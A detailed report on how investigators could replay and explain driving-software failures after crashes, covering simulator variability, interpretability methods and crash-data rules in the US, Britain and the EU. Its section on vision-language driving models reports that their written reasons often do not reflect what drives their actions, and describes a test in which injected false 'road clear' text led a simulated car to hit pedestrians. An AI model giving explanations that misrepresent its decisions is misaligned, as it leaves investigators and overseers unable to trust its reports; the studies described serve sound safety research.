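All of this concerns open-loop replay, which shows what the software would have output on the recorded frames, with the car's movement fixed. The fixed movement is not a disadvantage if the investigator uses the original software, because the recorded frames already reflect what that software did.

A closed-loop simulation estimates what would have happened if the software had acted differently. If repaired software brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car is 14 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds, so the simulator has to create the view from there.

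Feng and colleagues' scenes use the simulator's own vehicles and buildings. These are adequate for testing a planner, but a simulated truck may not confuse a detector the way the real one did. A newer method builds the scene from the crash recording. A program can represent the scene as millions of small coloured blobs in three dimensions, then adjust them until the view from each camera position matches the recorded image. It can then produce images from positions the car never occupied.

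The reconstruction is least reliable where the recording contains the least information. It must fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, and its errors tend to grow as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. Lighting is hard to reconstruct in a night crash because the car's own headlights lit the scene. If the simulated car is 14 metres further back, an unlit vehicle should look dimmer than in the recording, but a simple reconstruction may leave it just as bright. The detector could then detect it too easily, and the test would exaggerate the benefit of a repair.

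Small visual errors can affect a network even if people don't notice them. Comma's engineers reported in 2025 that their networks could learn to steer by the flaws in shifted images. Closed-loop results can also depend on the choice of simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping network that was tested on the same 70-metre virtual road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third.

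### How much closed-loop results vary

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran an end-to-end network ten times through each of 220 scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator. They compared the number of safety violations of each type, such as collisions and running red lights, between runs. The results differed in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of these had at least three different results. In one scenario, another car sometimes cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe collision, and sometimes cut in from further back and caused a milder one.

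These figures reflect CARLA more than the network. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different results, although the researchers used a different driving network and easier scenarios. They also report that the average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. This measure exaggerates small differences because it multiplies 480 separate comparisons together, so runs that matched by 99.5% on each comparison would still score only about 9%.

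With this much variation, a single closed-loop test provides very little evidence. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs with no change to the software. An engineer who made a repair that had no effect and reran that scenario once would have an 80% chance of seeing no collision. Ten reruns would all avoid the collision about 11% of the time, and 20 reruns about 1% of the time.

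An investigator should therefore run the unaltered software many times first. If it rarely reproduces the crash, either the reconstruction is missing something important or the original crash depended partly on chance. It also helps to decide in advance how much variation between runs is acceptable, as *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) does for the paths of simulated vehicles and pedestrians. Otherwise, the investigator may be tempted to accept whichever runs support a favoured theory.

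### Software updates and the manufacturer's control

Carmakers can change driving software with an over-the-air update, so a car of the same model tested a month after a crash may behave differently from the one that crashed. The crashed car's own computer may also install an update when someone switches it on, which was one of the risks in the Key Largo case.

In the two Ford crashes, the NTSB identified the exact hardware and software versions. Both cars still had the factory-installed version of BlueCruise, which was also the latest. Anyone trying to re-run the software would at least know which version to ask Ford for.

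The Tesla investigation concerns crashes in glare, airborne dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. On June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects such conditions. When NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Based on Tesla's analysis, the agency wrote that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if it had been installed at the time.

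NHTSA's summary does not explain how Tesla reached that figure or what "affected" means. The new software might have prevented three crashes, or it might only have warned three drivers slightly sooner. Checking would require replaying the nine recordings with both versions of the software, and only Tesla, whose product is under investigation, has the recordings, the old software and the means to run it.

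### What an independent replay would require

The manufacturer would first have to keep every version of the software it released, including the weights, settings and maps. This need not take much space, since a network with a billion weights at two bytes each is 2 gigabytes, and one copy serves every car that ran it. The crash record would also need a fingerprint of the version in use (a short code calculated from the software files), so that nobody could substitute another version by mistake or on purpose.

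Investigators would then need a test bench with the same model of driving computer and equipment to feed it the recorded sensor data with the original timing. The manufacturer would not have to reveal its weights, because they could stay encrypted inside the computer while investigators supplied the inputs and read the outputs. If the manufacturer's staff operated the bench, an independent person could choose the tests and keep the results of every run, so that the manufacturer could not report only the favourable ones.

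The bench would have to reproduce the outputs that the car did save before anyone relied on it. For the Philadelphia crash, these would include six readings of "no vehicle" followed by the detection of a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. A match would be good evidence that the replay also got the unsaved outputs right, though weaker evidence for moments long before the saved ones. This check is another reason to record some outputs even when a car keeps all its sensor data.

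### From a replay to a cause

Suppose the car's images, software and memory all survived, and the detector failed to list the stopped vehicle in all 100 replays. The investigator now has the output that was missing from the crash data and knows that unlucky timing did not cause the miss. The investigator can then test possible causes by altering the images or, in a modular system, the messages between modules. If adding lit tail lights to the images makes the detector list the vehicle, the lack of lights probably contributed to the miss.

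Such a test can find a cause only among the things the investigator thinks to change. Feng and colleagues claim to identify the responsible setting for each accident, but in two types of accident, covering 7 of the 144 cases, no change of setting prevented the crash. They attribute these crashes to features the software lacked, such as a way to avoid a collision from the side. They acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting mattered. They also acknowledge that in an end-to-end system their method can identify the object that triggered the crash but not the fault inside the software.

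The tail-light test has the same limit. The detector may have learned to recognise vehicles at night mainly by their lights, or the added lights may have made a dark shape easier to detect. Either would produce the same test result, but a developer might need different training data to correct each one.

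## Methods for explaining a network's output, and how far to trust them

After a successful replay, an investigator can run the network from the hypothetical night crash repeatedly, read every activation and change any input. With the original inputs, the network plans to continue at 70 mph each time, although the stopped vehicle is visible in the images. Some methods for explaining such an output show whether information about the vehicle was present in the network. To find out whether the network used that information, an investigator has to change something and run the network again. These methods can narrow down where a fault lies, but there is still little evidence that they can identify its cause.

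### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affects an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly:

S(i, j) = |∂y / ∂x(i, j)|

Here x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and y is one output, such as the planned braking. A bright patch over the stopped vehicle would mean that small changes to those pixels affect the planned braking.

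A dark patch on a gradient map is harder to interpret. Suppose the network computes braking as E − 1 when E is above 1 and as zero otherwise, where E is its evidence for an obstacle. If the dim vehicle produces an E of 0.6, braking is zero and stays at zero when any pixel changes slightly. Every gradient is then zero and the map is blank, as it would be if the network had not responded to the vehicle at all. Gradient maps are therefore better at explaining why a car braked than why it didn't. The investigator could map the gradients of E instead, but would first have to find the activations that represent E.

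Many driving networks also compute attention weights, which set how much each patch of the image contributes to the next layer. Using them as an explanation requires no extra computation. A large weight on the stopped vehicle shows that the network took information from that patch, but not what the information was or whether it affected the trajectory.

Some saliency maps look convincing but hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the weights become random. Plain gradient maps did, but two popular alternatives, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same maps after the later layers had become random.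 A crisp outline of a car may therefore show only that the method traces edges well.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found another problem in GTRS, a research planner that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. The structure of its image layers produced strong values in the centre of the map, which could hide the real signal. In a system with a single forward image, a stopped vehicle in the lane would also appear near the centre, so an investigator could mistake this artefact for a response to the vehicle.

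### Probes, and the difference between present and used

A probe tests whether the activations in one layer contain a particular piece of information. The investigator runs the network on many images with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights with one for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The output, p, is the estimated probability that a vehicle is ahead. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the driving network.

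In the earlier example with three activations, the network slowed the car whenever A + B − C was greater than 1. A probe for "pedestrian" could learn the weights 1, 1 and −1 with a constant of −1. Its p would then be above one half for the three scenes with a pedestrian and below one half for the other three.

For the night crash, the investigator could train a probe on each layer. If p is high in the early layers and low in the last layer before the planner, the network probably lost the information about the vehicle between those layers. But a probe can also respond to something that accompanies stopped vehicles in its training images, such as hazard lights. And because images from one drive look alike, a probe can score well by recognising the place. For this reason, Motzkus and Bernhard kept whole drives out of the training data when they probed for the car's speed, acceleration and driving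 command. A low p is not conclusive either, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Even a perfect probe cannot show that the network used the information. In the three-activation example, another probe could identify daylight without error from A − B, but the rule for slowing does not depend on that difference. Observation alone cannot show whether a network uses a piece of information, because information it does not use can correlate with braking just as closely as information it does.

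An intervention can show whether the network uses A − B or A + B − C to decide whether to slow the car. A pedestrian at night produces activations of 0, 2 and 0 in A, B and C. If the investigator changes them to 2, 0 and 0, A − B changes from its night value to its day value, but A + B − C stays at 2 and the car still slows. If the investigator instead changes only C, from 0 to 2, A + B − C falls to 0 and the car no longer slows. The network therefore uses A + B − C, not A − B, for this decision.

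The same reasoning applies to whole cameras. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from the input to iPad, another research planner, the internal features they were studying did not change. A crash record could therefore contain clear rear-camera footage that had no influence on how the car drove.

### Sparse autoencoders and changes to activations

With a probe, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that sorts activations into recurring patterns without labels. It learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a dictionary of patterns, D:

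x ≈ Dz

The list z contains the strength of each pattern, or feature, and most of its entries are zero. The version that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS has 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. They named a feature by looking at the images that activated it most. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

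To measure how much a feature matters, they set it to its average value, reran the rest of the network, and recorded how far one of the planner's scores moved:

I = average of |f(z) − f(z with feature i set to its average)|

They also used a faster, gradient-based estimate to choose which features to test this way. In one scene, the most active features differed considerably from those that contributed most to the chosen path. For example, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active while the car planned to go straight, but it counted against that path.

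When Motzkus and Bernhard examined paths that would have hit the car, the "car ahead" features had much more influence on the collision scores, as they should in a sound planner. An investigator could run a similar check on the night crash by setting these features to the values they take for a lit vehicle at the same distance. If the network then plans to brake, the planner can respond to the features, and the investigator would look next at why the unlit vehicle did not activate them. If the network still doesn't plan to brake, the fault is more likely in the planner.

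That reasoning depends on naming the features correctly, and a feature's response to an image is a poor guide to its effect on driving. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that used one forward camera on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they amplified each of the most responsive features and measured the effect on planned braking.

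The two directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. This alignment, which Gagvani and colleagues call "consistently positive", is too weak for an investigator to rely on. Someone who saw a feature respond to a pedestrian and assumed that it caused braking would have the direction wrong in about four cases out of ten.

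They also measured where the variation in the features came from. About a third came from the image, alone or combined with other inputs, and the rest came from the route command and the car's recent motion. In the night crash, many active features might therefore reflect the car's steady speed.

Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Inserting one into GTRS lowered its driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 before Motzkus and Bernhard changed any features. The lost information could matter in a crash that depended on a faint vehicle. When they then switched off three features, the score rose to 0.593, with fewer collisions but slower progress. This shows that the features influenced the driving. It does not show what they represented, because many changes that make a car more cautious would also reduce collisions.

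### The smallest change that would have made the car brake

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original that leads to a different decision. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey of explanation methods, gives a common formula for finding one. The program searches for the altered image x′ that makes L as small as possible:

L = λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

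Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, y′ is the output the investigator wants, and d(x, x′) measures how much the image has changed. λ sets how much weight the program gives to reaching y′ compared with keeping the change small. For the night crash, y′ could be hard braking, and the search might return an image in which the stopped vehicle has its tail lights on.

A search for the smallest change that alters a network's decision might return an image that looks identical to the original. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that such a search can amount to an adversarial attack, which fools a network with tiny changes to many pixels. Suppose each of a million pixels affects a braking score by 0.00001 for every step of brightness. Changing every pixel by one step in the right direction would move the score by 10, and nobody would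 see the difference. The altered image would show that the network is sensitive to tiny changes, but not what an investigator should repair. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) therefore requires changes that a person can understand.

Early work on driving shows the method's appeal and a difficulty with it. In one scene, *SAFE* (2023) faded out the vehicle ahead, and the network's decision changed from "Stop" to "Go". This explanation is easy to understand and suggests that the vehicle mattered. In another scene, the program faded a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Because it made all three changes at once, nobody can tell which was necessary.

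An investigator can learn more by choosing the changes deliberately, for example by brightening the stopped vehicle in small steps and recording when the network starts to brake. Repeating the test on other images would also help. If adding tail lights made the network brake in 190 of 200 scenes with an unlit vehicle, a regulator would have good evidence of a weakness in every car with that software, even without knowing the mechanism.

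The edits have to be realistic. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs for removing objects from driving images. Five people rated the results, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The researchers still had to discard some images, such as those in which the red glow of tail lights remained after the program erased the vehicle. This problem would probably be common in night scenes.

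### Networks built around named concepts

A concept-based model is explainable by design because it first estimates quantities that people have named, such as "vehicle in lane" or "light is red", and then computes its decision from those estimates. In the night crash, the log might show 0.04 for "vehicle in lane". The investigator could change that value to 0.95 and rerun the final step to see whether the car would have braked. An object list from a side branch does not allow this test.

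GTRS is a partial example. It gives each candidate path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. In the night crash, such scores would show whether the network rated the straight path as safe, or rated it as dangerous but chose it anyway because it scored well on progress.

A score may depend on more than its name suggests. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a "car ahead" feature influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a close vehicle ahead often means a light is nearby. GTRS also gives the maximum traffic-light score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A collision score that works the same way could be high because the network recognised an empty lane or because it found no evidence of anything. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models score violations instead, so that a high value requires evidence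 of a violation.

### Reasons in words

Vision-language driving models can write a reason for each manoeuvre. In the night crash, the log might contain "keep speed since the road ahead is clear". Logging a 100-character sentence ten times a second for 20 seconds would take about 20,000 bytes, far less than a single uncompressed camera image.

Developers also hope that writing out the reasoning will improve the driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a fallen tree blocking the lane. A model with broad general knowledge could work out that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows a lane change, even if its driving data included few fallen trees. Foutter and colleagues distinguish this benefit from faithfulness. Written reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how the model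 chose its action.

Some designs make a faithful explanation unlikely. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that use reasoning, some systems generate text and a trajectory from the same visual features, with no explicit link from the text to the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues excluded the OmniDrive model from their tests because its planner does not use the reasoning text. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, the part that generates the trajectory receives both the text and the visual features, so it could rely mainly on either.

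Long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving. According to the survey, a faster model may keep the driving improvement it gained from training on written reasons but lose the connection between the reasons and the driving.

### Matching text is not proof of a cause

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) used a simulator to test a car's written reasons for its driving in two ways. They checked whether the car slowed when its text called for slowing. They also replaced the text, kept everything else the same, and measured how the planned path changed.

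As a research model called ORION approached a car stopped in its lane, its text and actions agreed at least 90% of the time. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from the stopped car. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such drops to the Alpamayo models slowing early, so that their text still included instructions to slow down when they were already crawling.

Replacing the text gave the opposite ranking. A text that ORION had written before braking shortened its planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres, so the effect did not depend on the text's meaning. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

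Alpamayo 1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of the text it was given. On an empty road, a text about a car ahead shortened the path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, while a text calling for acceleration lengthened it slightly. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving with the text about a car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues fed each model its own text through the same procedure in 24 experiments, and the planned paths did not change.

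When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a false statement that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the centre of the lane in three of four. Without the statement, it always stopped. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because the car was so easy to see. An unlit car at night might be harder to see, and a false statement could then contribute to a crash. However, the simulated scenes had clear weather, and Nvidia had trained the model on real images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar images may have exaggerated the text's influence.

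Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models, ORION and a research model called AutoVLA on real driving images. They altered the decision in a model's own text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much the path changed, subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording. They compared this change with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether, with the text unedited, the path ended on the side the text named.

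| Model | Path ended on the side named in the text | Effect of altering the decision in the text, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 253 of 276 scenes (92%) | 0.5% to 10% |
| ORION | Too few scenes to judge | −1% to 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) | 2% to 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 14% to 19% |

A negative figure means that the altered decision changed the path less than the harmless rewording did.

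AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, but changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. Deleting the text had a larger effect, at 19% to 26%. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the content of its text, although its path matched the stated direction no more often than a coin toss would. The two studies used different scenes and editing methods, but both found that agreement between text and path is a poor guide to whether the text affects the driving.

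Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect 19% as large is not necessarily small. For Alpamayo 1.5, that effect moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The direction test may also exaggerate the mismatch, since it could count a slight nudge to the left on a right-hand bend as a contradiction.

Written reasons are probably better evidence of what a network registered than of why it acted. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the images and ran the models again, the new text no longer described the object as present. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, every model's text mentioned a stopped car in the vehicle's lane at least 99% of the time. If the log for the night crash mentioned a stopped vehicle, some part of the network had very likely registered it. But the text can also include objects that aren't there. With a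 pedestrian in the lane, this happened in 50% to 72% of cases for ORION, depending on distance, and in 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models.

### Training reasons and actions to agree

Developers can reward a model during training when its actions match its reasons. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1.5 this way, and Nguyen and colleagues think that is why text affected its planned path three to five times as much as it affected Alpamayo-R1's.

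Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to check five links: from the image to the scene description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre, from the manoeuvre to the path, and from the justification to the path. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for matching a human driver's path.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The gain in consistency is large, but Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final results, so the driving model may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini rates well. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of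 human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the link.

They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

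Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation must be consistent with the network's output to be faithful, but that consistency does not prove faithfulness. A network could compute its path directly from the image and separately write a text that fits. Training for consistency could make an investigator's job harder by removing the obvious contradictions that would reveal an unfaithful explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking consistency while the car is driving. A recorded mismatch would give an investigator reason to doubt the text, but a match would not establish what caused the output.

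Good driving does not make a model's written reasons more reliable either. *More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 study that Manalu and colleagues summarise, found that models could still plan well without written reasoning or without images, but did worse without other text inputs. *RFEval* (2026), which tested reasoning models outside driving, found that accurate answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

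After a crash, an investigator could also ask the model questions, such as whether it would have braked if the vehicle's lights had been on. Rerunning the network on an image with the lights on is a much better test. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The models that answered well were no better than the others at planning paths for altered scenes. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but it gives no support for treating such answers as evidence of what a car would have done.

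### A standard for use after a crash

Before using one of these methods to establish a cause, an investigator should know how often the method is wrong, whether another party can repeat the result, and whether the method has found the right cause in failures that researchers already understood. US federal judges consider testing and error rates when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues knew of no standard for explainability in autonomous driving.

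Each method meets at least part of this standard, as the table shows. Repeating any of the tests also requires the exact network and its inputs.

| Method | Known error rate | What another party needs to repeat the result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency and attention maps | None for finding causes | The same map formula and settings |
| Linear probes | Measurable on labelled images, but only for whether information was present | The labelled images or the trained probe |
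| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers can measure the information lost, but not easily how many feature names are wrong | The trained autoencoder and the images behind each feature name |
| Changes to activations | None for finding causes | A record of each change |
| Counterfactual images | None for finding causes | The edited images |
| Concept-based models | Measurable for each concept on labelled images | The definition of each concept |
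| Written reasons as logged | None for finding causes | The settings and random seed that produced the text |
| Edited written reasons | No false effects in the 24 control experiments, but none for finding causes | The edited text and the same random seed |

Outsiders could run many of these tests because developers had published the networks. Tests on ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 have been repeated the most, with two independent groups studying how the networks' text affects their driving. To test a carmaker's private network, an outside party would need an arrangement such as a supervised test bench.

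None of the studies of driving networks described here tested its explanation method on crashes with a known cause. Researchers could do this by deliberately training some networks on flawed data, in which cars slow only for vehicles with lit tail lights, and others on data without this flaw. They could then give both kinds of network to analysts who don't know which is which. Wan et al. and Sun et al. have used inserted faults to test their tools for modular software.

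Such a test would also show how far to trust a finding. Suppose a method flags 90% of crashes caused by the tail-light fault and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the fault causes one crash in ten, the method would correctly flag nine of every 100 crashes and wrongly flag another nine, so only half of its flags would be right.

Until researchers have measured such error rates, it is safer for an investigator to report the effect of a specific intervention, such as that adding tail lights made the network brake in 190 of 200 scenes, because another party can check it. None of these methods can yet support the claim that the network mistook the stopped vehicle for empty road.

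## What rules on recording, access and explanation would achieve

An investigator can re-run a network or test an explanation of its output only if the inputs were kept and the investigator can use the software. No US rule requires manufacturers to keep those inputs or provide that access for driver-assistance systems. Proposals to change this tend to combine four duties, which would help in different ways. The table applies each duty to the hypothetical car that hit an unlit stopped vehicle at 70 mph.

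| Duty | Gap it would close | What it would add | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record system status | The car never kept it | Assistance was on, with no fault and no warning | Whether the software detected the vehicle |
| Record outputs and inputs | The car never kept them | The object list was empty, although the camera images show the vehicle | Why the detector missed it |
| Give access and the means of replay | Only the manufacturer can read the file or run the software | The car brakes in a re-run with tail lights added | What the network had learned about lights |
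| Make the reasons interpretable | The record is complete but nobody can interpret it | An account of why the network treated the vehicle as empty road | Whether that account is faithful, unless someone has tested the method |

A right to read a file does not help if the file is empty, as it was in San Antonio. In the Miami case the file existed, but the plaintiffs could not get it for years.

### The Williston crash and the 2017 recommendations

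The US debate about these duties began with a crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, in which a Tesla using Autopilot hit a tractor-semitrailer and the Tesla's driver died. It was the country's first fatal crash involving partial automation, according to the NTSB's chair, Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*. In September 2017 the NTSB made three recommendations about data:

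- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash, including the system's control status and how often and for how long it acted.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for what new vehicles capture, and to make the data readily available to at least the NTSB and NHTSA.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with these systems on.

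These recommendations covered status, some access, and the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. The department never wrote the definition that would have determined whether they also covered detected objects. It passed H-17-37 to NHTSA, which then had to both write the definition and apply it.

In 2020 NHTSA told the NTSB about its work with SAE and the United Nations on recording standards. The NTSB welcomed this work but replied that its three recommendations were about Level 2 cars (NTSB letter, 2022). It had already rated NHTSA's response to all three as unacceptable.

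After investigating several more crashes, the NTSB (2021) reported in another letter that the event data recorders (EDRs) in its recent automation cases did not show whether the system was active or what it had detected and classified. Investigators had to get that information from manufacturers because nobody sold a tool for reading data stored outside the EDR.

The same letter describes NHTSA's plan to oversee lower levels of automation by looking for defects and using its enforcement powers instead of writing new regulations. The NTSB objected that this meant waiting for problems to occur. The plan makes crash data more important, because a regulator that looks for defects after crashes needs records that would show them.

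### The rule NHTSA planned and then dropped

NHTSA has considered adding automation data to Part 563 more than once. In 2019, when it withdrew a proposal to require EDRs, it said it was examining whether to revise the data elements to account for advanced safety features. But its 2022 proposal for longer recordings did not add any such elements. NHTSA argued that data on the brake, accelerator and steering "will assist in understanding the performance of these technologies". The NTSB disagreed, because those items give only limited insight into how a Level 2 system behaved before a crash.

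NHTSA's argument holds for some crashes. In Katy, the pedal data explained why the car accelerated. But in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the record of a steady speed with no braking would have looked the same whether the assistance was off or was on and failed to respond to the stopped car.

In autumn 2024 the government's regulatory agenda included a plan to issue an advance notice seeking comments on adding data elements for partial automation. According to the NTSB, NHTSA terminated the plan, and it no longer appeared on the agenda in 2025. An agency issues an advance notice before it writes a proposal, so a binding rule would still have been some way off.

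### What the 2026 list includes and leaves out

After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB closed all three 2017 recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and issued new ones. In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that every new Level 2 car records, at a minimum, system availability, engagement and refused activation, driver alerts, and system faults (H-26-3).

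In the Ford cases, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. Even Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system to retrieve that module's data. Part 563 already requires a commercially available reading tool, so adding the new items there would let police read them too. If the rule had also required cars to log the alerts they delivered, and not just those their software requested, the record could have shown whether the Philadelphia driver received a collision warning.

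The list does not include what the system detected, even though the same NTSB report names "system hazard detection" among the critical information that remains inconsistent and inaccessible without federal requirements. A Philadelphia record that met only the new minimum would show BlueCruise engaged, with no fault, but not the six readings of "no vehicle", which are the best evidence of a perception failure in that crash.

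Two other parts of the 2017 recommendations are missing. The new list does not include how often and for how long the system acted, so a car could comply without recording a braking request. None of the 2026 recommendations covers mileage either. Under a separate recommendation, H-26-2, cars would notify their makers of reportable crashes, which would improve the count of crashes but not show how far the cars had driven.

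The NTSB does not explain why it left out detections. It may have expected NHTSA to accept a short list of status items more readily, and such a list would fit more easily in an airbag module. NHTSA could still add detections because the recommendation sets only a minimum.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to reply within 90 days, a deadline that passed in mid-July. It is unclear whether NHTSA has replied. In June 2026, NHTSA's published list of open NTSB recommendations still included the three from 2017 and none from 2026, but its newest entry was from January 2024, so the list is probably out of date.

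In the May 2026 rule that delayed longer EDR recordings, NHTSA wrote that it would treat the EDR and the DSSAD as "distinct systems with separate regulatory trajectories" until a global regulation was ready for it to evaluate. This leaves Level 2 cars without a rule on automation data.

NHTSA may be concentrating on how automated cars drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements could prevent crashes without making those that still happen easier to investigate.

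### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would cover Levels 3 to 5. It would require a manufacturer to have a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk, and to give it to NHTSA on request. The bill would also create a national repository of crash reports.

The crash reports required by the bill would contain little that an investigator could use to examine the software. Companies would have to report the time and place, the vehicles involved, whether the crash involved a vulnerable road user, any injuries, whether a local authority investigated, and a summary of the circumstances. Each report would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learned of it, whichever was later. The bill would not require vehicles to record anything, and it would stop states from imposing their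 own crash-reporting duties on these manufacturers.

The bill would also end the Standing General Order's application to vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Brooks (2026), testifying to a House committee on an earlier draft, objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. He also wanted regulators to learn about incidents that did not end in a crash, such as a system disengaging. The bill would, however, require quarterly mileage reports for five years, which researchers need to calculate crash rates.

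A subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the bill to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. The vote count comes from *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a page on the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us, and the date comes from *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026).

Another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report their monthly mileage by model, software version, road type and location, as well as certain injury crashes and unplanned stops, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki. The requirement would also cover some cars with driver assistance. A regulator could then check whether crashes became more frequent after a software update, but would still not know what the software detected in any particular crash.

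### Britain's incident inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with access. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles and can compel people to supply evidence. Their purpose is to find ways to reduce risk, not to assign blame. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies responsible for these vehicles to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances.

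An inspector with these powers could demand a crash file without waiting for a lawsuit, including for crashes that end in confidential settlements. But inspectors can collect only data that exists, and the Act leaves the details of what vehicles must record to regulations and authorisation requirements. It does not authorise Level 2 cars as self-driving, so a crash like the one in Philadelphia would fall outside the scheme. The government planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody can judge how well the inspectors perform.

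Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle generally compensates people hurt in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore needs evidence that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident, but does not have to prove why its software failed. The insurer may still need that explanation if it sues the manufacturer.

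### European liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Two of its articles are relevant to crash data.

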